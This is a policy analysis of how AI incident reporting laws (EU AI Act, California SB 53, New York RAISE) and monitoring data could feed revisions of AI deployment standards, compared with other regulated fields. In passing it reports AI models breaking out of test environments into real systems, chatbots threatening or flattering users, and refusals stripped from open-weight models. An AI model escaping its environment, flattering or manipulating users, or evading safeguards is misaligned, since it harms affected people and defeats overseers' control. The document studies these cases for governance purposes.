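A search can miss incidents even when the company holds every record. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR. They contained a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then scanned about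 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no others as serious.

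## What AI laws require to be reported after release

Anthropic published its break-ins voluntarily, but a few laws now require some reports of this kind. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. Reports can help revise a deployment standard only if they contain enough information to judge the rule and someone has the job of using them to change it.

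### Europe's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others perform tasks listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications or ranking emergency calls by urgency.

Article 72, as reproduced in Springlex's copy of the Act (2024), requires the provider (usually the developer) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data stay with the provider unless an authority asks for them.

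Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a guide by the law firm Olarte Moure, lists what counts: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten if someone died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

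The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines on these duties in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned to have a final version in force by 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The draft gives wrong classifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but these are reportable only if they caused, or probably caused, one of the listed harms (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025). Violations of fundamental rights count only on a large scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*), so a hiring tool's unfair rejection of one applicant would not have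 to be reported.

These thresholds keep the paperwork manageable, but authorities will hear only about failures that hurt someone. Near misses are more common, so they usually give the earliest sign that a change has made a system worse. For example, Waymo's vehicles drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so the federal crash-reporting order did not cover the problem.

### The dates after the digital omnibus

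In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. It did so because the harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and companies can follow them to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

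| Provision | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models | since 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 72 and 73 (monitoring and serious incidents) | since 2 August 2026, on paper |
| New ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent | since 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's guidance on monitoring plans | due by 2 September 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list | from 2 December 2027 |
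| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | from 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's first full evaluation of the Act | due by 2 August 2029 |

The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they took effect in August 2026 as planned. But the postponed sections include the rule that defines a high-risk system, so few if any providers are likely to file a serious-incident report under Article 73 before December 2027.

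Even then, many systems will be exempt. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly, and a provider that sold one unit in time can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Because providers of the old systems will have no duty to report, it will be hard to compare old and new AI systems the way researchers compared Florida houses built just before and just after the code. The exemption also gives companies a reason to release early and avoid redesigns, which would make the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the rule.

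The omnibus also dropped the Act's requirement that the Commission impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template, so that firms can fit monitoring to their own organisation. This makes pooling data harder than in the FDA's Sentinel network, whose partners share a common format. If two makers of hiring software each choose their own measures, an authority may have no figures it can compare.

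### General-purpose models in Europe

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), and the template's fields follow a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15.

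In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office and the public, and warn that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public learned of them (Euronext, *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

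These early notices evidently left gaps. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A reporting system should at least provide a count of incidents. The question about changed practices is more promising because the answers would let the Commission check later whether the changes worked.

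All of these deadlines start when someone becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but its staff didn't find it until August, so no deadline was running for about seven months. Because companies can report only the incidents they find, a company that searches its records thoroughly will seem to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

### California and New York

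California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

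Few incidents will have to be reported. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists four kinds: unauthorised tampering, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control, and deliberate evasion of safeguards. The statute counts tampering and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. An analysis by the California State Assembly summarises catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would probably not have to be reported unless the model had also deceived its own developer.

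From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised totals, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters points out. The original reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is required to review only those that developers file, so the yearly total will depend partly on how many public reports its staff choose to review. Legislators could learn very little from a report of two incidents at unnamed companies with an unknown number of users.

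New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports.

Federal law could still displace both states' rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute in mid-August 2026. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule need not require developers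 to send reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them while SB 53 remained in force.

### One misranked emergency call

Suppose a company uses its own frontier model to build a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and releases it in January 2028. On 1 March the system gives a call about a heart attack in Lyon a low priority. The ambulance arrives late, and the patient dies. On 6 March the dispatch centre works out what happened and tells the company.

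Because someone died, the company must report by 16 March. It reports to the AI Office, which the omnibus put in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office passes the information to the authority of the country where the company or its EU representative is based, which may not be France. The company must investigate. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

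If the same thing happened in Sacramento, SB 53 would not require the company to report it, because a wrong ranking that kills one person is not a catastrophe and the model was doing its assigned job, though badly. If engineers instead discovered on 6 March that the model had been overriding dispatchers' corrections and that they had been unable to stop it, this might count as loss of control, which the company would have to report by 21 March. If the system were still taking calls, the company would also have to warn an authority by 7 March.

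It is hard to judge from the reports whether the system is safe, because they leave out how many calls it handled. Suppose that human dispatchers make one fatal ranking error per 500,000 calls. If the system had ranked two million calls, we would expect people to have made four such errors, so one death would be a good result. If it had ranked 50,000, one death would be ten times the human rate, though a system no worse than people would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one death.

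The version of the model matters too. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that retraining, recalibration and similar changes can alter a system's answers without triggering a new assessment under the AI Act. If the company had updated the model on 20 February, a jump in misranked calls after that date would be the best clue to the cause. California's four fields don't include the version. The draft EU template has a section on the system, but a product name alone would not identify which version was running on 1 March.

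Neither law provides a comparison group either. The natural one is dispatch centres that don't use the system, but the company can't access their records. The company probably has the number of calls and the model version, since Article 72 requires it to collect performance data, but it doesn't have to include them in the report. The AI Office can demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data, so it could obtain the missing information one case at a time.

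### What monitoring can measure so far

Regulators who demanded better data would find few agreed ways to produce it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, examines this problem using three workshops and 87 papers. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted quotations from the workshops and papers into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

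NIST's own summary, *New Report*, lists the main gaps. Monitoring methods lack trusted guidelines or standards, and the systems for sharing information, including about incidents, are immature. Practitioners struggle to detect when a system's performance has declined, and commercial competition makes oversight harder. Practitioners also have not settled how often to monitor, or whether the frequency should depend on the level of risk.

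Sorting quotations shows what practitioners worry about but not how common each problem is, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably take monitoring more seriously than most. Rao and colleagues also exclude measures of how widely people have adopted AI. That is sensible for a report on monitoring individual systems, but a rule-maker needs those measures to calculate an incident rate across the whole market.

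Researchers studying what goes wrong after release have mostly had to use public databases. For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) began with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They then used automated text analysis to look for evidence that the companies had done what various rules require.

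Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators detected 456 of the 480 incidents (95%), and the companies' own monitoring detected the other 24. In 77.1% of cases, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Organisations recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

The 95% figure measures how incidents become public more than how companies find them, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose companies detect 800 of 1,000 faults themselves and quietly fix nearly all of them, so that only ten enter the database. Outsiders find the other 200, and 190 of those enter the database. The database would then show outsiders detecting 95% of incidents, even though companies had detected 80% of the faults.

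The most striking result is weaker still because of how the incidents were coded. Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of Article 72 monitoring in 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, against 5.3% of the others, and they suggest that internal monitoring may contribute directly to better compliance. But they counted the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company's monitoring had caught was likely to count as monitored almost by definition. A lack of evidence of monitoring also doesn't establish a breach, since Article 72 did not apply for nearly all of the period and covers only high-risk systems.

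Public databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But they can't show whether a rule has made a kind of failure rarer, because the number of entries also depends on press interest, much as reports about a drug can multiply after a television programme covers it.

### Which reports can change the rules

Only the EU has a complete written process for turning incident reports into rule changes. National authorities must report to the Commission any serious incidents they learn of. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. Article 7 lets the Commission add or remove high-risk uses itself. The criteria for doing so include harm that a kind of system has already caused, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. Such a change takes effect unless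 the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

Only providers of high-risk systems have to file under Article 73, so their reports cover only uses already on the high-risk list. To decide whether to add a new use, the Commission will have to rely on complaints, research and the press. To remove a use, it must be satisfied that the use no longer poses a significant risk. A shortage of reports is weak evidence of that, because companies may not be looking for incidents.

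The route is also limited to changing the list. If reports showed that the Act's accuracy requirements were too weak, the Commission would have to propose a new law or request a better standard. The Act does not require anyone to send incident reports to the bodies that write the standards.

Timing is another problem, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements but left the review dates unchanged. The Commission's first full evaluation, due in August 2029, will now cover 20 months of evidence on the listed uses instead of three years. An earlier report, on whether the list needs new areas, is due in August 2028, eight months after the requirements start. Any harm that takes more than eight months to surface will miss that report and perhaps the evaluation too.

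The EU has already changed the list of banned practices once. In the omnibus it added systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, citing the widespread use of such systems since it adopted the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, two years and four months after the Act entered into force. The evidence can't have come from Article 73 reports, because Article 73 did not yet apply. This was a case of what McCray and colleagues call "reality bites back", though the Act's annual review gave lawmakers a natural opportunity to respond. The ban also creates a small feedback loop, because a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have adequate safeguards and correct misuse that people report.

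California's process for revising its rules is much narrower. Each year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommend any changes to the legislature. Those definitions determine who the law covers. The review does not cover what counts as a critical safety incident or what developers must do to prevent one. The first recommendation and the first incident report are both due by 1 January 2027, so the report can hardly inform the recommendation. Any change also needs a new bill. New York's yearly reports may persuade legislators, but they do not oblige anyone to amend the rules.

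Europe has no set process for amending its rules in response to reports on general-purpose models either. The Commission can adjust the thresholds for classifying models as a systemic risk, but the Act ties such changes to advances in technology, so incidents are at most an indirect reason for them. The code of practice is easier to change. The AI Office can encourage companies to revise it, and the omnibus removed, as unnecessary, the Commission's power to approve codes through formal legislation. An incident report on one of the most capable models could therefore change practice soonest through the code, which companies sign voluntarily.

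## What the cases have in common, and how AI differs

Sentencing, drug labelling, building codes and vehicle safety all use observed outcomes to revise their rules, but each field handles some steps of that process much better than others. The table compares them with AI. The time from rule to evidence doesn't include any wait for the rule to be amended.

| Field | Outcome measured | Exposure known? | Who holds the data | Time from rule to evidence | Comparison group | Observed behavioural response | Who can amend, who can block |
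|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Reoffending after release | Yes | Sentencing Commission; FBI | About 6 years (2014 drug cut) | Similar people who served full terms | Prosecutors' cases clustered at a new threshold | Commission amends; Congress can reject |
| Drug labels | Side effects, self-harm, deaths | Not from reports; yes from insurance claims | FDA, manufacturers, insurers | 7 years (bupropion); disputed after two decades (antidepressants) | Good for the drugs, poor for the warnings | Fewer diagnoses and prescriptions | FDA can order changes; it must approve any weakening |
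| Building codes | Storm damage, insurance claims, energy use | Partly; wind at each house is an estimate | Insurers, permit offices, utilities | 3 to 24 years (Florida) | Houses built just before the code | Possibly more air conditioning; no riskier building sites in Florida | States amend; legislatures can exempt or pause |
| Vehicle rules | Crashes | Rarely; Waymo publishes its mileage | Police, NHTSA, companies | One summer for a first estimate, 12½ years for the long-term one | Previous model year; human drivers | Drivers seem to have grown used to the third brake light | NHTSA amends; the White House budget office must approve data collection |
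| AI | Answer quality, reported incidents; seldom harm to users | By developers; seldom in reports | Developers | Days for a visible fault; unknown for most harms | Possible through random assignment, seldom used for harm | Training on user ratings helped produce flattery | Companies amend their own rules; legislatures amend laws |

### What makes a loop work

Compulsory, complete records make it easier to revise rules from observed outcomes. The Sentencing Commission could estimate how many sentences an amendment would change because courts must send it every case. The FDA, by contrast, could not calculate a rate from a count of voluntary reports about weight-loss drugs.

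But complete records don't settle a question by themselves. American death certificates record nearly every death, and researchers have still argued for two decades about whether the antidepressant warning increased suicides. California's houses all had energy meters, but the best-known test of the state's energy code came out 38 years after the first standards. Police files leave out mileage and many crashes, yet NHTSA reached a credible estimate of the brake light's effect because the files had much the same gaps for cars with and without the light. Gaps in the data do the most damage when the rule itself changes them, as when doctors stopped diagnosing depression after the antidepressant warning.

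A complete record can also begin too late. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that most studies of unequal sentences look at sentencing alone. Those studies adjust for the sentence that the guidelines recommend, which already reflects prosecutors' decisions about charges and plea bargains, so they miss any unfairness in those decisions. Records of reoffending after release depend partly on how closely people are supervised. About a third of the people who reoffended in the study by Hunt and colleagues had done nothing worse than violate a court order or the terms of supervision, and officers who supervise more closely will find more violations. For AI, developers' logs may cover every conversation but not what happens after the user closes the app.

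The best comparisons came from rules that did not apply to every case. Florida's old houses remained beside the new ones, and cars without the third brake light stayed on the road. The rules were slow to help as a result, but their effects were easy to evaluate. By contrast, a new drug warning reaches every doctor at once, and a software update can replace every copy of the old version within weeks, leaving no comparison group. An AI company can keep one by leaving some users on the old version, but it must decide to do so before the update goes out.

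Revising a rule from its outcomes therefore seems to require harms common enough to count, records whose gaps don't change with the rule, cases the rule doesn't affect, and someone with the power and a regular occasion to act. The first cut to crack cocaine sentences met all four conditions, and it led to the cut for all drugs. For most of the history of Florida's building code, damaging hurricanes were too rare to meet the first condition. The antidepressant warning lacked both consistent records and unaffected cases.

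### Waiting after the evidence is in

By May 2007 the Sentencing Commission had written four reports to Congress on cocaine sentencing. The fourth, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Report to the Congress* (2007), notes that Congress had not acted on any of the earlier reports' recommendations for new law. Congress changed the ratio between crack and powder in 2010, fifteen years after it rejected the Commission's attempt to change it. By comparison, the follow-up of people released early took five years.

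The rejection may have slowed other amendments too. Smita Ghosh argues from Commission records and oral histories that it changed the Commission's culture, and that later commissioners worked by consensus and moved cautiously on politically sensitive subjects. This kind of delay is hard to detect because nobody counts the amendments that commissioners never proposed.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Florida took almost ten years to bring in a statewide code after Hurricane Andrew, but ended the Panhandle exemption within about two years of the 2005 storms. For bupropion, most of the wait was for the trial. The long-term brake light figure gave no reason to amend the rule, so it can't test the pattern. The delay after the evidence arrives seems longest where a legislature must agree and no recent event has alarmed its members. An AI company can change its own standard in days, but a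 legislature that writes an AI standard into law will face the same delays as Congress did with crack sentencing.

### Who looks for side effects

Agencies tend to measure the outcome a rule is meant to change, and outsiders often find its other effects. The FDA analysed antidepressants, while academics studied how the warning affected diagnoses. The Commission tracked reoffending, while Tuttle, a university economist, discovered the clustering of crack cases, a finding that required much more than the Commission's own sentencing data.

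Vehicle safety is the main exception. NHTSA published a plan to measure the benefit of the third brake light, and its own staff later found that the benefit had shrunk. Florida's building commission also paid for the survey that found the weak soffits. An agency can find unwelcome results about its own rule if it commits early to looking for them.

Outsiders who study AI depend on developers for most of their data. School officials and television reporters could film a robotaxi passing a bus, but nobody outside a company can watch a million private conversations. Regulators are in a similar position, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated firms use the volume and technical complexity of what they submit to gain control over decisions.

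### Loosening and tightening

A body that wants to relax a rule should ask how large an increase in harm the data can't rule out. A finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence, because small studies often miss real differences. The FDA comes close to this standard when it removes a warning, and the sentencing studies were large enough to rule out a big increase in reoffending.

Governments have loosened rules for quite different reasons. California paused new housing standards because of costs, NHTSA narrowed its crash reporting partly to cut paperwork, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late.

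Part of the reason may be the order in which evidence arrives. A builder knows the cost of a stricter code at once, but the benefit appears only in a storm. Drug warnings work the other way, because patients who go untreated are harder to spot than patients the drug harms. A body that follows the evidence as it comes in will tend to relax building codes and keep adding drug warnings. AI safeguards resemble building codes. A company can see within days that a filter annoys its customers, while the disaster the filter might prevent may never appear in the data.

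### How AI differs

**The product changes quickly.** *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. It gives the example of rules, such as California's, that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers can now also make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers, which such a threshold does not count.

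Evidence goes out of date in the same way. If a harm takes three months to surface and two to analyse, and the developer replaces its model every two months, users will be two versions further on by the time the analysis is ready. The result is still useful for a standard about something every version must do, such as answering suicidal users safely, but it is of little use for deciding whether the current model is safe.

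**One system serves thousands of uses.** A third brake light does one job, so one number can describe how well it works. Suppose 99% of requests to a chatbot concern coding and 1% concern medicine. An update cuts the rate of poor answers from 2% to 1% in coding but raises it from 2% to 10% in medicine. The overall rate falls from 2% to about 1.1%, so a reviewer who looks only at that rate will approve the update.

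Tests before release may also miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. A fault in one widely used model can also spread to every product built on it, so failures in a hospital and a bank may have the same cause without either being able to see it.

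**Nobody can observe or recall open-weight copies.** Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it could not take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Users can switch off any filter supplied with such a model and retrain it to remove its built-in refusals.

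Old houses are also hard to change, but engineers can find them and count how many lost their roofs. With open weights, no one knows how many copies are in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models hosted by companies and modified versions posted publicly. It also discusses watermarks and hidden fingerprints that could trace a copy to its source, though these are harder to maintain once others control the model. Such signs can reveal a new kind of misuse, but they can't be used to calculate its rate.

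Some feared AI harms are too rare or too severe to learn from, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, and a safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so a decade without one is almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works. Florida could rebuild after Hurricane Andrew and then change its building code, but a much larger disaster might leave nobody able to revise the rule.

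### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. Researchers disagree about which risk is greater.

In September 2024, during the debate over a California AI safety bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should hold "highly committal" policy to a high standard of evidence. They feared that major laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. The antidepressant warning supports their argument better than any AI example, because the FDA knew far more about the drugs than about the effects of a boxed warning.

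They asked for more transparency from developers, reports of harm after release and early-warning systems. They also wanted researchers and officials to agree in advance which policy should follow from which finding. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared. Supporters of this approach also want governments to speed up evidence-gathering, for example by protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

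Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence is biased before any policymaker sees it, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation, and supporters of evidence-based policy acknowledge this.

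Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also warn against trusting a clean record, noting that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Their main proposal distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because process rules produce the evidence. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the EU had enacted a requirement to report on monitoring after release.

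Leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things process rules would require, which answers the objection that such rules are burdensome. Critics might also object that process rules lead to stricter ones, but if legislators later go further, it will be because the information persuaded them. The way prosecutors responded to the 280-gram threshold suggests a better objection. If an incident report can trigger restrictions, a company has a reason not to look for incidents. Process rules should therefore require companies to look for incidents as well as report them.

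The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both want transparency, monitoring and incident reports, and Bommasani and colleagues also suggest a registry of capable models. The case for requiring records before harm is proven is strong. NHTSA required crash reports on automated vehicles without first proving them dangerous, and the order did not stop anyone from driving. The two sides disagree mainly about restrictions, and the phrase "highly committal" is too vague to settle that disagreement.

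*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a middle course of acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, monitoring the outcomes and revising. NHTSA did roughly this with the third brake light. The approach works when a wrong first rule does limited, visible damage.

### Which harms suit which method

Revising rules from observed outcomes works well for harms that happen often, become visible quickly and stop when the developer changes the system. Robotaxi crashes fit this description. So do poor answers to people in distress and misranked emergency calls, if someone records the total number of conversations or calls. For these harms, it is reasonable to require good evidence before imposing a burdensome restriction, because the evidence will accumulate and the mistake can be corrected.

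Revising rules from observed outcomes works less well for slow harms. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A hospital could learn from that result, but by then the developer might have replaced the model. A rule about how doctors use such tools, such as one requiring regular practice without them, would still apply after the model changed. Hidden harms, such as a hiring tool's unfair rejections, need compulsory records first, because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated other applicants.

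Rules for rare catastrophes have to be set in advance. So do rules for releasing the weights of dangerous models, even when the harm is common, because developers can't recall weights once they are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They suggest staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. Limited access reveals little about what people will do after they remove the safeguards, so developers also need to try removing them before release.

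Rules set in advance can still change with evidence from smaller failures. Engineers in Florida examined the nails in damaged roofs, and Anthropic changed its practices after its models broke into real systems during tests. Such evidence is much better for finding weak safeguards than for confirming that a safeguard is strong.

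## The data an AI standard-setter would need

Anyone planning to revise an AI deployment standard has to decide what to record before the standard takes effect. Campbell could study years of Connecticut road deaths because the state had already counted them. If a developer keeps no log of which filter its chatbot was running, nobody can work that out a year later. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, gives similar advice about rules in general. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014), ACUS urged agencies to design new rules so that later review is easier, and in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2017) it encouraged them to collect data at every stage, starting before they write the rule.

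Suppose bad medical advice from chatbots leads to an injury in 2 of every million conversations, and a standards body writes a standard to cut these injuries by 25%. The body would need eight kinds of data to find out whether the standard works.

| Data | What to record | Who holds it now | Earlier case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Conversations and users, by type of use and user group | Developers, and companies that build products on their models | Reports on weight-loss drugs, with no count of users |
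| Version and safeguards | Exact model, instructions, filters and settings at the time of each event | Developers and product companies | Waymo's school bus fault, which began with one software release |
| Outcomes | Events under a fixed definition, with severity levels, linked to outside records | Hospitals, police, insurers and courts | ChatGPT's distress figures, which stop when the user closes the app |
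| Reporting rate | Share of independently found events that someone had also reported | Nobody | Injury crashes that police never hear of |
| Baseline | The same measurements from before the rule | Developers, if they keep logs | Connecticut's record year for road deaths |
| Comparison group | Users or companies the rule does not yet cover | Nobody, until someone sets one up | The boxed warning on antidepressants |
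| Signs of avoidance | Models just outside the rule, and users who move to them | Developers, in part | Crack cases clustered at 280 grams |
| Expected effect | Size and date of the predicted change, written down in advance | The body itself | The third brake light, with a forecast of 33% and a result of about 4% |

### Counting use by type and by user

No single organisation holds all of the exposure data. The developer knows how much people use its model, and companies that build products on the model know what the products are for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics but that disclosure is limited overall.

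Without these data, researchers have to guess. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60% to 33% even though the number rose.

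Both trends depend on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to every chatbot in both years, so their exposure figure could grow only if the number of users did. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share was probably lower in both years. Their simulation gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while exposure rose, and a 32% chance that the trends were too flat to classify. Developers could replace most of these assumptions with counts.

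The body would need data on the mix of uses as well as the total, because a change in the mix can change the overall injury rate. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that personal conversations made up about 35% of chat use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If the injury rate were 4 per million in personal conversations and 1 per million in all others, the overall rate would be about 2.05 per million on weekdays and 2.5 at weekends. That 22% rise, with no change in the chatbot, is nearly as large as the effect the body hopes to detect.

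A standard-setter would also need separate counts by user group. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers. A figure for all users could hide a rise among teenagers.

### Versions and safeguards

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that every incident report name the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a log of changes for each new version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that monitoring data should be complete enough to trace the system states, inputs, outputs and interactions that led to an incident. The log should cover safeguards too, because a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. When ChatGPT began flattering its users, OpenAI's first step was to edit the system prompt, a change that a log of model names would not have recorded.

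Even a full log doesn't show what a new version caused. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality or take over the user's moral judgments and personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The paper does not attribute the rise to those models, because the mix of people who submit ratings may also have changed. Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks.

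### Outcomes that keep the same meaning

Public incident databases have no fixed unit of harm. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for cases like those they were estimating. The model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of harms they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm.

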